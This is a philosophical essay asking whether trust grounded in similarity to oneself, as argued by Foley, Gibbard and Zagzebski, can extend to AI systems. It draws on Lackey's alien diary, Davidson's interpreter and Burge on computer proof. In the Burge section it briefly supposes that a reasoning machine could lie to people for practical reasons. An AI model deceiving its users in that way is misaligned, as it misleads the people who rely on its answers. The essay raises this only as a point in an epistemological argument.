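# Can trust based on similarity to oneself extend to the judgments of AI systems?

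## The argument from trusting oneself to trusting similar minds

People can't check their eyesight, memory and reasoning without using at least one of them, so anyone who has opinions holds them partly on trust. Richard Foley, an American epistemologist, based an argument about trusting other people on this fact in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001). Roughly, he argues that someone who trusts their own mind without proof, but gives none of that trust to minds much like their own, needs a reason for the difference, and most people don't have one.

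### Foley's two routes to trusting a stranger

Foley argues against the epistemic egoist, who is willing to believe other people only after gathering evidence that they are reliable, such as a doctor's record of being right or a newspaper's habit of correcting its mistakes. Foley calls the authority other people gain this way derivative, because it comes from the egoist's own checking. He defends universalism, the view that other people's opinions carry some authority before anyone has checked them, and he calls this authority fundamental. In an earlier version of this dispute, David Hume thought that people are right to believe testimony because they have observed reports and facts going together, while Thomas Reid thought that trust in testimony needs no such support. Foley's conclusion is close to Reid's, but he argues from a premise the egoist already accepts, which is self-trust.

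Take a thinker, Ann, and a stranger, Ben, about whose reliability she knows nothing. Reconstructed in steps, the similarity route goes like this:

1. Ann trusts her own faculties and most of the opinions that they have given her. She is reasonable to do so, although she has no proof of their reliability that does not already rely on them.
2. Ben's faculties and surroundings are broadly similar to Ann's.
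3. If Ann trusts one source of opinions without proof, then consistency requires her to give some trust to any relevantly similar source, unless she knows of a difference that matters.
4. So Ann must, to be consistent, give some trust to Ben's opinions.

The influence route begins in the same place but goes through Ann's education:

1. Ann reasonably trusts her own opinions, as before.
2. Other people largely formed those opinions. They gave her a language, a stock of concepts, ways of finding things out, and most of her information.
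3. Ann's opinions could hardly be reliable on the whole if the people who formed them were not.
4. So Ann must, to be consistent, give some trust to the people who formed her opinions.
5. Ben is not relevantly different from those people.
6. So Ann must give some trust to Ben's opinions too.

Foley's charge of inconsistency concerns whether Ann can justify treating her own faculties and Ben's differently. She trusts her own without independent evidence that they are reliable, so if she demands such evidence for Ben's, she applies two standards to what look to her like two instances of the same thing. This is not a contradiction, since her eyes could be good and Ben's bad. She can avoid the inconsistency by giving up trust in herself, which few people can do for long, or by identifying a relevant difference between his faculties and hers. Foley allows for the second option, because the resemblance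 between human minds is a contingent fact that Ann believes on ordinary grounds. She might find grounds to think the resemblance fails for a particular person, or for some other kind of thing that gives answers.

The argument from influence is less independent of the argument from similarity than it looks. By itself, it supports Ann's trust only in people who influenced her, such as her parents, her teachers and the writers of the books she has read. To extend that trust to Ben, we must also claim that he is not relevantly different from them. This is another claim about similarity, though a more modest one, because Ben has to resemble the people who taught Ann but need not resemble Ann herself. The argument works better against an egoist who wants to keep her own opinions and discard everyone else's. She cannot separate the two, because removing what came from other people would also remove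 the language she needs to check opinions.

For people who played no part in Ann's education, such as members of a distant culture, Foley's argument rests on similarity. Their customs and theories may differ a good deal from hers, but like her they see medium-sized objects in daylight, remember yesterday better than last year, and live in a world of weather, food, illness and other people. The argument requires only broad similarity of this kind.

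The conclusion is weak, but it is surprising because it applies even to complete strangers. Suppose Ann is in a station she has never visited and learns that Ben, a stranger, thinks the north exit is closed. She does not know how long he has been there or how often he is wrong. On Foley's view, she has a reason to believe the exit is closed even without evidence about Ben.

The conclusion is weak because Ann's reason to trust Ben is only prima facie, meaning that it holds unless something defeats it. Ann may notice that Ben is drunk, or that he has just stepped off a train and cannot have seen the exit. If the subject calls for training, she may learn that he has none. Foley has a separate rule for cases in which Ann already holds a contrary opinion. He does not claim that Ben is as reliable as Ann, or that she must end up agreeing with Ben. For Foley, how far Ann should trust one of her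 own opinions depends on how confident she is of it and how deeply embedded it is among her other beliefs. The argument does not determine a corresponding degree of trust in Ben's opinions.

Foley's argument concerns other people's opinions, however Ann learns of them, which sets it apart from much of the literature on testimony. *A paradigm-based explanation of trust* points out that finding out that someone believes something, and using that as support, is quite different from having that person tell you so. On assurance views, a speaker who tells Ann something takes on responsibility for her believing it, and her right to believe it depends partly on that. Foley's argument doesn't need a speaker, so it works equally well if Ann reads Ben's opinion in a diary he meant nobody to see. It does require that there be an opinion, and that faculties somewhat like Ann's produced it.

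He applies the same reasoning to Ann's own past and future opinions. Her opinions of ten years ago came from faculties much like those she has now, and they helped to form what she now thinks, so she has some reason to credit them even where she has forgotten what they rested on. If she could learn what she will think ten years from now, she would have some reason to credit that too. These cases are a useful test of egoism, because an egoist who demands a track record from every stranger should explain whether she also demands one from her younger self, whom she may resemble less in some respects than she resembles a colleague.

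### Gibbard on norms and Zagzebski on conscientiousness

Allan Gibbard had made an argument of this kind a decade earlier, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), for normative judgments, which are judgments about what it makes sense to do, believe or feel. On his theory, someone who calls an action or a feeling rational is expressing acceptance of norms that permit it, not reporting a fact about it.

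Gibbard distinguishes several ways in which one person can influence another's view on a normative question. In Socratic influence, Ben asks Ann questions until she sees the answer for herself, so she takes nothing on his word. Ben has contextual authority when he is better placed than Ann to see what follows from norms they share. The contested case is fundamental authority, in which Ben's acceptance of a norm counts in its favour for Ann even though she cannot derive it from her own norms. Gibbard argues that she cannot reject all such authority. She has to give her own normative judgments some credit, or she could not think a question through at all. Those judgments came in large part from other people, through upbringing and conversation, so in crediting them she treats that past influence as good on the whole. It is then hard for her to explain why the same sort of influence should count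 for nothing today.

This is recognisably Foley's influence route, but restricting it to norms changes the role of track records. If Ann wonders whether to trust Ben about train times, she can in principle compare his statements with when the trains run. If she wonders whether to trust his sense of when resentment is called for, she can assess his past judgments only by relying on other normative judgments, hers or someone else's. An egoist about norms therefore can't give Foley the reply open to an egoist about train times, that Ann can check Ben's record and should do so.

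Gibbard also takes seriously the idea that a community of judgment may have limits. People whose starting points are too far from one's own might fall outside the group whose members give weight to each other's judgments. Shared human faculties would then not be enough for fundamental authority about norms, and people would also need some common ground in what they already accept.

Linda Zagzebski's argument in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) is more ambitious and relies on a different shared feature. She starts from the claim that people, before they reflect, naturally desire truth and trust their faculties to satisfy that desire. On reflection, they find that they cannot show that their faculties lead to truth without circular reasoning, and that the reasonable response is to keep trusting them while aware of this limit. A person who reflects in this way will notice that other people have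 the same desire and the same general powers. If she accepts that like cases call for like treatment, she owes them the same kind of general trust she gives herself.

So far Zagzebski differs from Foley mostly in emphasis, though she adds the desire for truth. The larger difference is in what Ann trusts in herself. She trusts her faculties most when she is conscientious, since she knows what they produce when she is tired or wants a particular answer. As Brown explains in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* (2025), Zagzebski takes being conscientious to mean using one's faculties to the best of one's ability to get to the truth. So when Ann has grounds to think that Ben is conscientious, she sees in him the quality she relies on in herself, and his opinion gives her a stronger reason than a mere stranger's would. Zagzebski later builds her account of authority on this idea.

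The result is trust at two levels. The general level covers strangers, as Foley's argument does. The particular level requires some information about Ben, but not necessarily a record of how often he has been right. Ann may see him look twice, admit a doubt or correct himself. The two philosophers can therefore rank the same people differently. Suppose Ann has a twin with the same eyes, the same schooling and a habit of saying whatever comes to mind, and a foreign acquaintance with a very different education who takes great pains. The twin ranks much higher on similarity of faculties and surroundings, but the acquaintance ranks higher if conscientious effort is the shared feature that matters most.

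This contrast is part of a wider division between two camps in theories of intellectual virtue, which Kallestrup and Cavasin (2025) describe in *Epistemic deferral, gnoseology, and intellectual ethics*. Responsibilists, including Zagzebski, think of the virtues as character traits of a responsible inquirer, such as open-mindedness and perseverance. Reliabilists think of them as stable faculties that tend to lead to truth, such as perception and memory. Two minds can be similar in one of these respects but not the other.

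| Version | What Ann trusts in herself | What the other mind must share with hers | What its opinion then gives her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foley, similarity route | Her faculties and the opinions that they produce | Broadly similar faculties and surroundings | A prima facie reason, even from a stranger |
| Foley, influence route | Opinions that she took over from other people | A hand in forming her opinions, or relevant likeness to the people who had one | A prima facie reason, even from a stranger |
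| Gibbard | Her judgments about what it makes sense to do, believe or feel | A capacity for such judgments, formed through life and talk with others, and perhaps some common starting points | Some weight on normative questions |
| Zagzebski, general trust | Her natural desire for truth and the faculties that serve it | The same desire and the same general faculties | A prima facie reason, even from a stranger |
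| Zagzebski, trust in particular people | Her faculties when she uses them conscientiously | Conscientious effort to reach the truth | A stronger reason |

Only Zagzebski requires the other mind to want something, namely the truth. Foley's argument from similarity would apply even to a creature that had human-like perception and memory but no interest in truth as such, and simply registered what was in front of it.

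### Does the step from self to others hold?

All of these arguments rely on treating like cases alike, so a critic will look for a difference between the cases. The most obvious difference is that only one of the minds is Ann's own.

In "The Moral Evil Demons" (2010), an essay on moral disagreement, Ralph Wedgwood argues that it can be rational to place a basic trust in one's own intuitions that one could not place in another person's. An intuition here is a state in which something simply seems to a person to be so. When it seems to Ann that an act would be cruel, she can come to believe that it would be without first forming a belief about her intuition and reasoning from it. Ben's intuition can affect what she believes only through her beliefs about him, namely that he has the intuition and that his having it is some indication of the truth. Ann's basic trust in her own intuitions is rational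 because only they can guide her directly, so she need not think that they are better than Ben's or that they are reliable because they are hers.

Wedgwood seems to be right about the psychology, but it is less clear how much this weakens Foley's argument. Wedgwood describes how information reaches Ann, which does not settle how much it is worth as evidence. Suppose Ann finds an old notebook in which her younger self wrote that a certain promise was unfair. She no longer has the intuition, only a belief that she once had it, so her access to it is as indirect as her access to Ben's intuitions. Most people would still say that the entry gives her some reason to think the promise was unfair, even if she hasn't worked out how often she was right at nineteen. Wedgwood could insist that she treat the notebook as a stranger's. The asymmetry would then be between Ann's present intuitions and all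 others, including her own past ones, which would leave her own mind with very little special standing.

A second reply concedes more. Foley does not need trust in others to be basic in Wedgwood's sense. Ann's trust in Ben can depend on her belief that he is a human being with faculties much like hers. This is the sort of intermediate belief that Wedgwood says is necessary, and Ann has it before she knows anything about Ben in particular. But "fundamental" then becomes a slightly misleading word for the authority of Ben's opinion, because that authority rests on a general belief about human likeness. The egoist was wrong to demand evidence about Ben, but right that some supporting belief is needed. This concession is small for human strangers but large for any source about which the general belief is missing or doubtful.

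Wedgwood's asymmetry might still matter where Ann and Ben disagree, because Ann's own intuition still influences her directly and Ben's does not. But if the asymmetry means that her intuition gives her a weightier reason than his does, then his intuition still gives her a reason.

Frederick Schmitt's "Testimonial Justification: The Parity Argument" (2002) criticizes the form of this reasoning. A parity argument starts from the premise that Ann may rely on her own perception and memory without proving them reliable, and concludes that she may rely on others in the same way. This works only if whatever excuses Ann from giving a proof in her own case is also present in the other case, and having similar faculties does not guarantee that. One natural explanation of the excuse is that she has no alternative. If she stopped relying on her own perception, memory and reasoning, she could not think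 at all, so it would be pointless to demand that she do so. But she can decline to rely on Ben and still think, although she will know less, perhaps much less. If Ann is excused because she has no alternative, the excuse does not cover relying on Ben, however alike they are.

The best answer draws on the influence route. Ann can decline to rely on Ben, but she cannot decline to rely on other people altogether, because they have influenced nearly every opinion she has. Trusting the people who shaped her education is therefore no more optional than trusting herself. This answers the egoist who imagines having some beliefs formed without anyone else's influence, but it does not fully explain why Ann should trust Ben, who had no part in her education and whom she can ignore.

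A reply on Ben's behalf has to question the claim that Ann's self-trust is excused only because she cannot avoid it. Foley holds that trusting oneself is reasonable as well as unavoidable, in the sense that a person who thought hard about it would not find fault with it by her own standards. If self-trust were only something Ann could not help, there would be nothing in it to commend or to extend to others. But if it is reasonable, she can presumably cite reasons for it, such as that her faculties seem to agree with one another, that using them carefully has seemed to work, and that she has found no good ground to doubt them as a whole. Hardly any of this is unique to her. So the criticism succeeds if self-trust rests on necessity alone, but is weaker if it rests on how things look to a reflective person. I think "relevantly similar" therefore has to cover the grounds for trust as well as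 the way the two minds work.

Hmm, the third critic would not call himself an opponent of trust in others at all.

Sanford Goldberg, in "Self-Trust and Extended Trust: A Reliabilist Account" (2013), treats self-trust and trust in speakers as parallel, much as Foley does, but explains both by reliability. On a reliabilist theory, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield truths, whether or not the believer can show that it does. When Ann trusts her memory, that process takes place entirely in her own mind. But suppose Ben looks at the exit, remembers what he saw and tells Ann, who understands him and takes his word for it. Goldberg counts all of these steps as part of the process behind her belief, so whether her belief is justified depends partly on how well Ben does his part.

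Goldberg's account does not depend on consistency or on similarity itself. Suppose that Ann meets two strangers who are equally like her as far as she can tell, but only one is reliable. On Foley's view, she has the same prima facie reason to trust each of them. On Goldberg's, only the belief she takes from the reliable stranger can be justified. A belief she takes from a source quite unlike her can be justified in the same way, provided that the source is reliable and she accepts its reports in a reliable way.

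Foley's best reply is that he and Goldberg are answering different questions. He wants to know what it is reasonable for Ann to think from her own perspective. She cannot directly check whether Ben is reliable, but she can consider his apparent likeness to her. Foley also holds that a belief can be rational even if the process behind it is unreliable, and he separates the theory of rational belief from the theory of knowledge. The reply is fair, but if Ann wants the truth and considers Ben's likeness to her because she cannot observe his reliability, then likeness begins to look like a stand-in for reliability.

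### How similar, and in what respect?

Foley leaves "broadly similar" vague. For most purposes this is not a problem, because human beings are alike in so many ways that the question of which ones matter seldom comes up.

When two minds are only partly alike, an argument from trusting one to trusting the other depends on which properties they share. Schoonen (2022), in *Possibility, relevant similarity, and structural knowledge*, writes about how people know what is possible rather than about trust, but he sets out the general form of any argument from similarity: one thing has a certain property, a second thing is relevantly similar to it with respect to that property, and so the second thing has the property too. The similarity has to be relevant because any two things share endlessly many properties. Schoonen's cat and his pillow are both black and soft, and the pillow is an artefact,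 but nobody should conclude that the cat might be one. On the account he takes from research on analogy, shared properties are relevant if they are connected with the property in question, for instance by helping to cause it. If one solid table can hold up a laptop, that is a reason to expect the same of another table that is also solid, but not of one that merely has the same colour.

If the property in question is reliability rather than the ability to hold up a laptop, Ann needs to know which of her features make her reliable, because Ben has to share those features. She can't learn this from her trust in herself, since she trusted her faculties without proof that they work, and therefore without an account of why they work. Schoonen draws the corresponding conclusion for his own topic, that anyone who argues from relevant similarity must already know which features are connected to the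 property, or have a shortcut that makes this knowledge unnecessary.

If Ben, another human, shares nearly all of Ann's cognitive features, he very probably shares the ones that matter for reliability, so she doesn't need to know which those are. With a source that shares only a third of her features, she does need to know, because that third may not include the ones that matter. This suggests that the support from similarity is not proportional to the number of shared features. It may stay strong while the likeness is nearly complete, and then come to depend on a theory of what makes minds reliable, which Ann may not have.

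Which similarities matter also depends on the subject. If Ben cannot tell red from green, he is still similar enough to Ann for her to trust him about whether the train is moving, but not about whether the signal is red. So there is probably no single threshold at which a mind becomes similar enough. Since Foley's conclusion is that we have a reason for trust, of unspecified weight, it seems natural to let the weight vary with the subject and the degree of similarity.

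Sharing Ann's opinions matters less than sharing her faculties. Kusch argues in *Disagreement, Certainties, Relativism* (2018) that an epistemic peer, someone roughly one's equal in intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias, need not share all of one's certainties. He discusses Ludwig Wittgenstein's imaginary tribe who price wood by the area a pile covers and ignore its height. They may not mean by "a lot of wood" what others mean, and the practice may suit their way of life, so they need not be mad, even if they look it. Kusch suggests that one might call them distant peers, people who do what we would do in their setting. But if someone flatly denies that Ann has two hands, she should suspect a misunderstanding or a fault in the other person's mind, because she has far more evidence that she has two hands than that this person is her peer. So people can differ quite widely in opinion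 and still be alike in Foley's sense, but some differences are evidence that they are not.

Whether an AI system is similar enough to Ann depends on which argument the similarity is meant to support, because a system can have one of the three candidate shared features without the others. A language model that has learned from human writing has drawn on many of the same sources as Ann, which is the kind of link the argument from influence relies on. Its faculties are much less like hers, and whether it makes a conscientious effort at all is a further question.

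Much depends, finally, on why similarity matters in the first place. Suppose that it matters only as a sign of reliability. A toy calculation shows what follows. Let there be two sorts of mind: sound ones, which answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and poor ones, which do no better than a coin. Ann takes her own mind to be sound. Let *s* be the probability that Ben's mind is of the same sort as hers because of their common nature. Failing that, he is a random draw from a population in which a quarter of the minds are sound, and the chance that he answers correctly is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.6. Overall, then, his chance of being right is

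0.9*s* + 0.6(1 − *s*) = 0.6 + 0.3*s*.

If *s* is 0.8, Ann should expect him to be right 84 per cent of the time. For a much stranger mind, with *s* at 0.1, the figure is 63 per cent. Similarity matters, but even the lower figure is well above zero, because a mind can be unlike Ann's and still be good at answering questions.

Suppose each of them now answers a thousand questions of the relevant kind and gets 900 right. Ann should expect both to get about 90 per cent of further questions of that kind right. She no longer needs the value of *s*, which was a way of estimating something she can now observe more directly. On this reading, a source needs no minimum likeness to Ann, and the question "in what respect?" becomes an empirical one about which respects predict correct answers on the subject at hand. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) states the track-record argument for deferring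 to AI systems but rejects the stronger conclusion that their verdicts should replace one's own reasons. The track-record argument contains no step about likeness.

Suppose instead that similarity matters in its own right, because consistency forbids Ann to treat like minds differently. A good record is then a separate reason to trust a source, not a substitute for similarity. If Ann trusts herself but ignores Ben, she is inconsistent. If she ignores a source unlike her that has an excellent record, she misjudges the evidence, which may be a worse mistake, but this is consistent with trusting herself. She has neither reason to trust a source that is unlike her and has no record. Zagzebski's version of the argument fits either view. If Ann values conscientiousness because it tends to lead to truth, a good enough record might substitute for it, but not if she values it as what makes another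 person a fellow inquirer.

Foley's list of defeaters supports reading similarity as a sign of reliability. Drunkenness, lack of training and a history of mistakes cancel the reason that Ben's opinion gives, and all three indicate unreliability. If similarity carried weight by itself, it is hard to see why learning that a very similar person is usually wrong should remove that weight, as it plainly does. The sign reading fits Gibbard's cases less well. In those cases, nobody can check past judgments without making more judgments of the same kind, so direct observation of reliability cannot replace similarity as evidence, and Ann may have nothing else to go on.

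## Thought experiments and arguments about minds unlike ours

Ann could give Ben, the stranger in the station, some trust before she knew anything else about him because she believed he was human. Philosophers have invented speakers whom nobody could believe to be human. Most of these philosophers were asking whether a hearer needs evidence in favour of trusting a speaker or only a lack of evidence against it, but their cases also show how much trust remains when the speaker is not like the hearer. Some of the arguments from this debate don't mention likeness, so they are the natural ones to apply to a machine.

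### Lackey's alien diary

The epistemologist Jennifer Lackey describes one such case in *Learning from Words* (2008). Perrine's *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* quotes the case and replies to it. Sam, an average adult, is walking in a forest when he sees someone drop a book. He can tell by looking that she is an alien, but he knows nothing about her kind or her planet. After she disappears, he picks up the book, which seems to be a diary in English. On the first page he reads that tigers ate some of her people while they were exploring Earth, and he believes it. In the story, the entry is true and its author is reliable.

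Lackey still thinks Sam is plainly irrational to believe it. For all he knows, the aliens accept deception as normal. Their language might be "Twenglish", which looks just like English but uses the negation sign to affirm things. What looks like a diary might also be their science fiction. She concludes that a hearer must have some positive reason to accept what a speaker tells them, although she doesn't think such reasons are enough on their own.

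Foley could agree with her about Sam. Foley's argument from similarity requires believing that the other mind is broadly like one's own, and Sam has little basis for that belief beyond the alien's seeming to explore places and keep notes. The case is therefore a problem for people who would trust any speaker, but not for Foley. It doesn't show that Sam needs evidence of similarity, though, because he also lacks a record of accurate alien diaries, which would support trust just as well.

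It is also less clear that the diary gives Sam no reason to believe what it says. An entry supports a claim if its author was more likely to write it when the claim is true than when it is false. The possibility that the book is fiction weakens this evidence but doesn't reverse it. Only lying and Twenglish reverse it, and Sam would have to think them about as likely as honest English for the entry to provide no evidence. Sam may therefore have a weak reason to believe the entry, but it would come from his guesses about aliens, not from consistency with his trust in himself.

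Perrine accepts that Sam does not know about the tigers, but denies that this refutes non-reductionism, the view descending from Reid that some beliefs based on testimony have support that does not come from perception, memory or induction. On Perrine's account, Sam's belief starts with such support and then loses it to a defeater. Like most adults, Sam knows many ways testimony can go wrong. When the speaker is human, his experience lets him dismiss the stranger ones. For example, he has learned that practically nobody speaks a language that only looks like English. But all of that experience is with humans, so he should doubt whether an alien is reliable, even without evidence that this one is unreliable.

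Perrine tests his diagnosis by changing the story. If Sam finds a similar diary without seeing who dropped it, and assumes the author is human, Perrine thinks Sam knows what he has read. He says the same if Sam is a four-year-old who recognises the alien but has not yet learned how testimony can fail. The verdict about the child is hard to accept, since the child seems to know something that Sam in the original story does not, only because the child has learned less. Perrine explains that the standards a person must meet rise as they learn more about testimony.

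Lackey and Perrine both recommend that an adult who meets a new kind of speaker first learn something about that kind of speaker. Lackey's demand for a positive reason might therefore seem to have returned. If Sam needs to find out about aliens before he may believe one, it seems to matter little whether he lacks a positive reason or has a doubt he cannot remove. Perrine's answer, which does rescue the theory, is that missing evidence alone is not the defeater, since the child is missing it too.

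Having some reason to believe something is also different from knowing it. Martin Kusch, whom Perrine discusses, asks whether Sam may even assume that the alien is a person who could give testimony, yet he allows Sam a defeasible entitlement to his belief. Perrine grants the entitlement too, and says only that the defeater keeps Sam's belief from being knowledge. Foley's conclusion was also about defeasible reasons, so the alien case bears on his argument through the question of whether Sam has such a reason, and the philosophers disagree about that.

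Some of Lackey's doubts apply more strongly than others to a language model, a program that has learned to continue text from a vast amount of writing. Twenglish is hardly a worry, because the model learned its words from English speakers and mostly uses them as they do. The doubt about fiction is more serious, because the training text mixes novels and advertising with sincere reports, and an invented citation has the same form as a real one. Users are no longer in Sam's position of meeting a wholly new source, because they now have experience of how the machines perform.

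### Coady's Martians and Davidson's interpreter

Sam has one book and no way to check it, but the investigators in a case from C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992) can compare as many reports as they like with the facts. Coady is arguing against Hume. He reasons that if people learned by observation that reports fit the facts, they could have found the opposite, so he imagines a community of Martians whose reports do not match the facts at all.

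The investigators need a way to know that the Martians are making reports. To translate a Martian word as "tree", they must find Martians using it regularly in connection with trees. If nothing the Martians say fits their surroundings, the investigators cannot translate it and have no reason to think the sounds are reports rather than songs. Nor could a Martian child learn the word for trees from adults who used it at random. Coady concludes that the case is incoherent, because any practice of reporting already involves some fit between reports and facts. Nobody, then, could have discovered that fit in the way Hume supposed. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady ends by treating testimony as an irreducible source of knowledge, in many respects on a level with perception, memory and deduction.

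This deals with part of Lackey's worry, because aliens who had deceived one another about everything from the start would have no language to deceive in. But it rules out only a very thorough mismatch between reports and facts. Martians who were right about trees and rain, but wrong about everything more than a mile away, would be easy to translate. A community could also learn its words through honest use and start lying later. Coady's defenders can fairly say that he needed only some fit between reports and facts to refute Hume, but someone deciding whether to believe a particular Martian needs more than that.

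Donald Davidson drew a stronger conclusion from similar ideas in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge", written for a 1981 congress. He imagined an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language and can observe only which sentences the speaker accepts, and when. What the speaker accepts depends on both what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. The interpreter must therefore assume that the speaker is mostly right about plain matters and assign meanings accordingly, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Davidson thought this assumption was more than useful, because he held that in the simplest cases a belief is about whatever typically causes it. If rain regularly leads someone to accept a certain sentence, then that sentence is about rain. He concluded that anyone an interpreter can understand must have mostly true beliefs.

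Nothing in this requires the speaker to have eyes or a brain, which makes it attractive for AI. The extension goes:

1. People can interpret an AI system's outputs as claims about the world.
2. A speaker whom people can interpret must be mostly right.
3. So the system is mostly right.
4. So its answer to a given question deserves some trust.

The first two steps use "interpret" in different senses. A reader understands a language model's sentences at once because English speakers have already given the words their meanings. Davidson's interpreter doesn't know the meanings in advance and must work them out from how the speaker interacts with the world. A trivial program could take true sentences from an encyclopaedia and insert "not" into each one. Anyone could read its output, though nearly all of it would be false.

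A defender might try to show that language models meet the more demanding standard. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) reviews the debate about whether their words refer to anything. Bender and Koller compare a language model to an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to predict their messages and tries to pass for one of them, although it cannot observe either island. They think its replies have no connection to what the people are discussing. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a word's history can fix what it refers to. Their example is Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory-deprivation chamber and whose only contact with the world is through text on a screen.

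Reynolds does not dispute that such words can refer, but argues that they can do so even if nothing can correct a new mistake. If a bridge on one of the islands falls down and nobody mentions it over the cable, nothing will stop the octopus from sending messages about crossing it. This makes it harder to extend Davidson's argument to AI systems, because his guarantee of truth depends on tying meaning to the causes of the speaker's own beliefs. If a system's words instead get their meaning from other people's use of them, the words can mean what they seem to mean even when the system gets a great deal wrong.

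The guarantee that a speaker is mostly right is disputed even for humans. An interpreter who shares a speaker's mistakes will count them as truths, so Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows everything and argued that it would still find the speaker mostly right. Foley himself objected, with Richard Fumerton in "Davidson's Theism?" (1985), that what such an interpreter would find, if there were one, does not settle how often actual people are right.

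The move from the third step to the fourth has a simpler fault. Most of anyone's beliefs are banal, such as that fire is hot and that Tuesday follows Monday. Suppose a system answers 950 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and gets all the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones right. It is right 96 per cent of the time overall, but only 20 per cent of the time on the hard questions, which are the only ones anybody would consult it about. Davidson's followers can reply that hard questions depend on easy ones, so a system that got the easy ones wrong could not begin on the hard ones. That is true, and it gives some reason to treat an odd answer about a rare disease as a mistake about the disease rather than as noise, but very little reason to believe the answer.

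### Burge on computer proof

Tyler Burge, an American philosopher, grounds trust in reason, whereas Davidson grounded it in agreement. Under Burge's Acceptance Principle, from 1993, a person is entitled to accept something that is intelligible and presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* sets out the argument for the principle in three steps: speech and writing indicate propositional thought, propositional thought indicates a rational source, and one can rely on rational sources to present truth. A rational source here is a being that perceives, remembers and reasons, forms mostly true beliefs in normal conditions, and corrects its errors. Graham (2016) points out in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* that it makes no difference to the argument whether the source is a human, a Martian or an intelligent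 blob.

Burge applied these ideas to machines in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998), which Duede and Davey explain and defend in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. The example is the Four Color Theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1977 by reducing it to 1,834 cases, which a computer took more than a month to check. No human can survey the whole proof. Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians know the theorem only in the way they know the result of an experiment, because they rely on the premise that computers running carefully written programs reliably give true outputs.

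Burge's reply starts from memory. Halfway through a proof, a mathematician remembers proving a lemma that morning and goes on from there. She does not test her memory first, and "my memory is reliable" is not a step in her proof. Burge calls memory a resource for reason, and holds that people are entitled to believe what such a resource gives them unless something counts against it. Appel and Haken's program is also such a resource, because it did their own reasoning for them, case by case, much faster than they could, whereas a thermometer is not, because trusting it goes beyond reasoning. They did not need evidence of the computer's soundness as a premise, though they would have lost their entitlement if they had learned that it was faulty.

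Evidence still has a role in this account. Duede and Davey say that people had to test the computer and the program to establish that they could carry out the reasoning. They count those tests as preparation, not as part of the grounds for the theorem. Even so, a mathematician who didn't know what the machine was doing would not be in Appel and Haken's position. Foley's argument also rests on a general belief about how alike people are.

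Burge's general principle requires only a rational source. As Duede and Davey read it, the computer case also requires likeness in one narrow respect. The process must be mathematically transparent, meaning that its users can say, at least in principle, what it is doing at each point and recognise this as something they might do themselves. The computer's silicon and speed are irrelevant. The two requirements are compatible because the rational source differs between cases. With Appel and Haken's computer, the source is the people whose reasoning the program carries out, and transparency connects the printout to them. A Martian needs no such connection because it is itself the rational source.

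A trained neural network has the connection only in part. People understand the procedure that trains it, but Duede and Davey argue that they generally cannot say what rules the finished network follows. They imagine a network that has learned to tell whether a graph can be coloured with four colours. It has never made a mistake, and it passes all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's cases. A mathematician would then have strong inductive grounds for believing the theorem, but could not say that the network had done the mathematician's reasoning, because nobody knows what procedure it follows. Burge's own comparison is with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius is right often enough, others may believe the results, but only on the basis of that record.

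Duede and Davey offer a way around this. If the opaque system writes its proof in a formal language, a transparent checking program can verify it line by line, and at any moment someone could say which inference the checker is on and which rule of logic it is confirming. People can then know the theorem through the checker, however the proof was produced. The computer-checked AI proofs of 2026 follow this pattern. Most of what people ask AI systems has no formal proof, so this method rarely applies outside mathematics.

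In other cases, a language model would have to be a rational source itself. Burge (1997), in *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory*, denies that his principle covers clocks, because people are not entitled to understand a clock's readings as assertions or other expressions of reason. A language model's sentences look far more like assertions. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people who rely on AI outputs already treat them as testimony. On this view, someone who trusts a system more on some subjects than on others, or based on its record, is adjusting its credibility as a speaker rather than treating its output as mere data. That conclusion does not seem to follow, because a cook can also learn from an oven thermometer's record to trust it more at some temperatures than at others, without taking it for a speaker.

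Even if a language model does reason, it may not be honest. Graham asks why a rational being, granted that its beliefs are mostly true, should tell others the truth. Burge answers that one of reason's functions is to present truth regardless of anyone's personal interests, so a liar falls short of full rationality even with good practical reasons to lie. Graham accepts that reason has the function of presenting truth to the one who reasons, but sees no proof that it also has the function of presenting truth to others. Assertion is an action, and practical reasons bear on actions, so a being could lie for good reasons without any failure of reason. This doubt matters more for machines than for people. Among humans, social life may supply the honesty that reason does not guarantee, but we would have to find out what supplies it in a reasoning machine.

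According to Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, Burge had by 2011 given up the related claim that testimony can supply purely a priori warrant, because hearers have to perceive the words. The same should hold for anyone who reads a printout. Burge kept the Acceptance Principle and its basis in reason, so his change of view affects the kind of support a hearer has but doesn't remove the entitlement.

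### Doing the same job

If a language model's answers don't come from anyone's reasoning, someone who defends trusting them can appeal to what the model does. Ann values her memory because it retains truths, and she would value it no less if she learned that it worked in a way she had never suspected. The function argument generalises this. On this argument, a machine that does the same job as a human faculty on some range of questions deserves the same trust on those questions, whatever its mechanism, and refusing it that trust would be a prejudice in favour of brains.

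*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives one reason to reject the premise. It introduces the word "epistemia" for a condition in which linguistic plausibility replaces epistemic evaluation: systems give fluent, convincing answers without going through the processes by which people form, test and revise beliefs. A defender of the function argument will reply that this objection is about mechanism, and that she asked only whether the answers track the truth. That is a fair reply, but she then has to show that the answers do track the truth.

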